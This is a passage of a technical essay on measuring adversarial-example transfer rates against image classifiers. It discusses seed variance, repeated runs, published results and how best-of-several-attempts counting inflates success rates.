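| Images | 1 source | 3 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.55 points | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.70 |
| 5,000 | 2.12 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 50,000 | 2.01 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Attacking 1,000 images on each of five source models takes about as much computation as attacking 5,000 images on one, and gives a smaller standard error (1.82 points instead of 2.12). But it requires training four more models, which on ImageNet may take far more computation than the attacks.

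With one source, the interaction between source and image doesn't affect the standard error, because image variance and interaction variance are both divided by n. With several sources, the mean is more precise if some of the variance is interaction, because the sources then give partly independent results on each image. If half of the 0.25 variance were interaction, the standard error with 1,000 images and five sources would fall from 1.82 to 1.52 points.

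The same formula applies to target models trained with different seeds. If an experimenter wants to generalise to new training runs of both models, the variance needs a term for each. Using a single target sets a lower limit on the variance, just as using a single source does.

### Measured differences between training runs

The two-point deviation above is an assumption, and there are few published measurements of the real value. The 2016 error rates from Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough comparison because their networks A and B differ only in the training seed. Each cell below lists the figure for A first, then the figure for B.

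| Attack | A or B as source, target C | A or B as source, target D | Source C, A or B as target | Source D, A or B as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53% / 54% | 45% / 48% | 53% / 55% | 47% / 51% |
| Basic iterative | 50% / 51% | 42% / 43% | 47% / 46% | 43% / 46% |
| Least-likely class | 31% / 34% | 27% / 29% | 31% / 30% | 30% / 31% |

Changing the source's seed moves the error rate by one to three points, and changing the target's seed moves it by one to four. But each rate comes from 1,000 images, and two independent samples of that size would typically differ by about two points even without any seed effect. The table is compatible with a deviation across seeds of two points or much less.

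Gubri and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments three times, each with a new seed, a new sample of 1,000 images and a newly trained source, but the same targets. They plot a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean, but their tables of transfer rates give only averages. The bands also combine the effects of images and seeds. A reader could separate them by subtracting the expected sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, from the variance between runs.

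Three runs are too few to estimate well how much transfer rates vary between runs. If the rates are normally distributed and three runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.0 to 12.6 points. With ten runs and the same measured standard deviation, the interval would be 1.4 to 3.7 points.

It is also unclear which CIFAR-10 tables contain averages over the three runs. The paragraph on the attack set-up in the first version of Gubri and colleagues' paper doesn't mention repeated runs. The later version does, but its table of transfer to nine targets at a limit of 4/255 has the same 36 success rates as the first version. Either those rates were already averages, or the table still shows single runs.

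Stable clean accuracy does not guarantee stable transfer rates. Gubri and colleagues also trained sources with l-SAM, which keeps the training loss low even when the weights shift by an unusually large amount. These sources had a clean accuracy of 94.6% and an average transfer rate of 85.5%, compared with 94.5% and 56.1% for ordinary training. Two runs of the same training method with matching accuracy could also differ in transfer, though probably by much less.

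Katzir and Elovici compared individual results rather than overall rates. They trained two VGG-19 source networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples on each with matching attack settings and tested them on 100 other VGG-19 networks. For the same attempt and target, the two sources gave the same result 80% of the time, but most of these matches were shared failures. When Katzir and Elovici left out examples that fooled no target from either source, agreement fell to 27%.

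Together, the two percentages imply that exactly one source succeeded in 20% of cases and both succeeded in at most 7%. So when one source succeeded, the other also succeeded no more than about 43% of the time. Two sources can have similar transfer rates and still succeed on largely different images, which is the interaction in the formula. HopSkipJump probably exaggerates this because it leaves its examples very close to the source's decision boundary, where a small change in the network matters most.

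The same arithmetic gives an average transfer rate of at most 17%, but an earlier experiment in the paper with the same design and one source averaged 36%. A 19-point difference is more than the choice of 100 images should produce by chance. Either the sources differed greatly, or the agreement table and the averages measure different things.

### Ten repetitions with new training data

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) repeats its transfer experiments ten times and changes more than the seed. In a test on handwritten 8s and 9s, each repetition splits the data again, trains the target on 5,900 images and the source on 5,900 others, and attacks 1,000 test images. The published transfer rates are means, so they don't show the spread across repetitions, but a statistical test shows how consistent one of the findings was.

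Simpler, more strongly regularised sources transferred better than complex ones of the same type. (Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.) The researchers compared the two versions in each of ten repetitions and counted how often the simpler one transferred better. If the versions were equally good, a count of ten would have a two-sided p-value of 0.002, and a count of nine would have 0.02. For all five types of source, including neural networks, the p-value on the digits was below 0.01, so the simpler version must have transferred better all ten times.

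This test doesn't need an estimate of the seed deviation, but it needs at least six runs to pass the usual 5% threshold. Three wins out of three give a p-value of 0.25, and five out of five give 0.06.

The work also measures how much a source's loss at a given image varies over ten training sets, and finds that attacks made on sources with more variable losses transfer worse on average. The suggested reason is that an attack climbs to a peak in the source's loss, and if retraining moves that peak, another model is less likely to have one in the same place. Unstable sources may therefore have lower transfer rates and larger differences between seeds.

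### Are the gains between attacks larger?

On CIFAR-10, l-SAM raised transfer by 29 points, far more than a seed deviation of a few points could explain. Smaller gains are harder to judge without repeated training, and Gubri and colleagues mention none for their ImageNet tests of nine existing attacks. With an ordinary ResNet-50 source, LGV, which collects extra versions of the source during further training, had an average success rate of 53.5%, compared with 47.0% for input diversity. Six of the other seven attacks were within 4.4 points of one another.

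| Attack | What it adds to I-FGSM | Ordinary source | l-SAM source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | More weight on gradients through skip connections | 29.3% | 51.5% |
| GN | Random changes to the source network | 27.8% | 52.8% |
| SI | Gradients from rescaled copies of the image | 26.9% | 56.7% |
| MI | Momentum | 26.8% | 59.6% |
| RAP | A search for flat regions of the loss | 26.2% | 56.2% |
| VT | Gradients from nearby points | 24.9% | 59.4% |

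Of the six attacks, SGM and GN rank highest on the ordinary source and lowest on the l-SAM source, while VT moves from last to second. A new seed changes a source much less than a new training method, so it should reorder the attacks less. Still, a lead of one or two points on one source could easily disappear on another.

A seed effect that raises both attacks equally cancels when a researcher compares them on the same source. What matters is how much the gap between them varies. If each attack's rate has a seed deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two attacks' seed effects, the gap has a deviation of

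σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

If two transfer rates each have a standard deviation of two points across training seeds, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.9 points when the rates have a correlation of 0.9, and 2.8 points when they are uncorrelated. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth requires training the source model with several seeds. McNemar's test on a single source model doesn't account for this variation, however many images it uses.

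Recent work on defences also reports small gaps without a spread. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares ways of training CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand direct attacks. Its main table gives one accuracy per method and no spread between runs. Under PGD, four of the older methods score between 52.4% and 53.4%, so even a deviation of half a point between seeds would leave their order uncertain. The best new method reaches 58.1%, so variation of that size would be less likely to erase its lead.

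### Counting the best of several attempts

An experimenter can also use randomness to raise the measured rate, by trying several times on each image and counting a success if any attempt works. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the rate after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds on 20% of single attempts, counting any success in five independent attempts raises the measured rate to 67% without improving the attack. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts on the same image tend to succeed or fail together. In each row below, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average.

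| Chance of success on each attempt (invented data) | Rate after five attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% on every image | 67% |
| 35% on half the images, 5% on the others | 56% |
| 80% on a fifth of the images, 5% on the others | 38% |
| 100% on a fifth of the images, 0% on the others | 20% |

Katzir and Elovici's experiments suggest that the lower rows are more realistic. Differences between images accounted for about 82% of the variation in how many targets an adversarial example fooled on CIFAR-10, and about 99% on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10, different perturbations of the same image often fooled different sets of targets, so another attempt against one particular target may help more than one would expect from these percentages.

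The attempts in best-of-several counting can be random restarts, where the attack begins from a different point each time, or attacks on several target classes, where it pushes the image towards a different wrong label each time. An experimenter can also test the image after every step and count a success if any version fools the target. Consecutive steps give nearly identical images, so they add much less than independent attempts would.

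*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* combines the last two. The researchers checked every step and, if an attack failed, drew another class, up to five in all. With 50 steps per attempt for PGD, an image could have up to 250 chances against each target model. This procedure suits their aim of finding the smallest perturbation that would work.

Choosing the best training run has a similar effect. If five sources are trained with equally good methods and their scores have a standard deviation of two points across seeds, the best will look 2.3 points better than average. Gubri and colleagues avoided this when they tuned l-SAM and its variants. They chose the settings using separate images, sources and targets, then trained three new sources for the reported results.

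### When an attacker gets several attempts

The access an attacker would need depends on how the experimenter chooses among the attempts. An attacker can run 20 restarts on the source model, keep the image with the highest source loss, and send only that one. This requires no information from the target model, so the result is an ordinary one-attempt transfer rate. If the experimenter instead keeps whichever of the 20 images fooled the target, the attacker would need to send all 20 or see the target's outputs.

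Submitting every version of an image is sometimes realistic. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter could submit five versions and needs only one to get through. The success rate after five attempts is then the right measure, provided that the filter doesn't block the account after the first failure. Checking the image at every optimization step is harder to justify, since it could take 50 submissions for one picture. An attacker who can make that many queries could also use the filter's responses to improve the image, so the fair comparison is with query-based attacks.

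Katzir and Elovici describe the opposite case, in which an attacker has only one attempt to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even an 80% chance of success may be too low if failure means arrest. A best-of-five success rate would badly overstate this attacker's chances.

When a defence is random, repeated attempts also raise the baseline success rate, which is the rate an attack would achieve by chance. Suppose a defence adds fresh noise to every input and misclassifies each clean image 2% of the time, independently on each query. An attack that did nothing would "succeed" on 2% of images in one attempt, on 10% in five, and on 64% if the experimenter checked 50 steps and counted any error. Experimenters could measure this baseline by running the unaltered images through the same number of queries.
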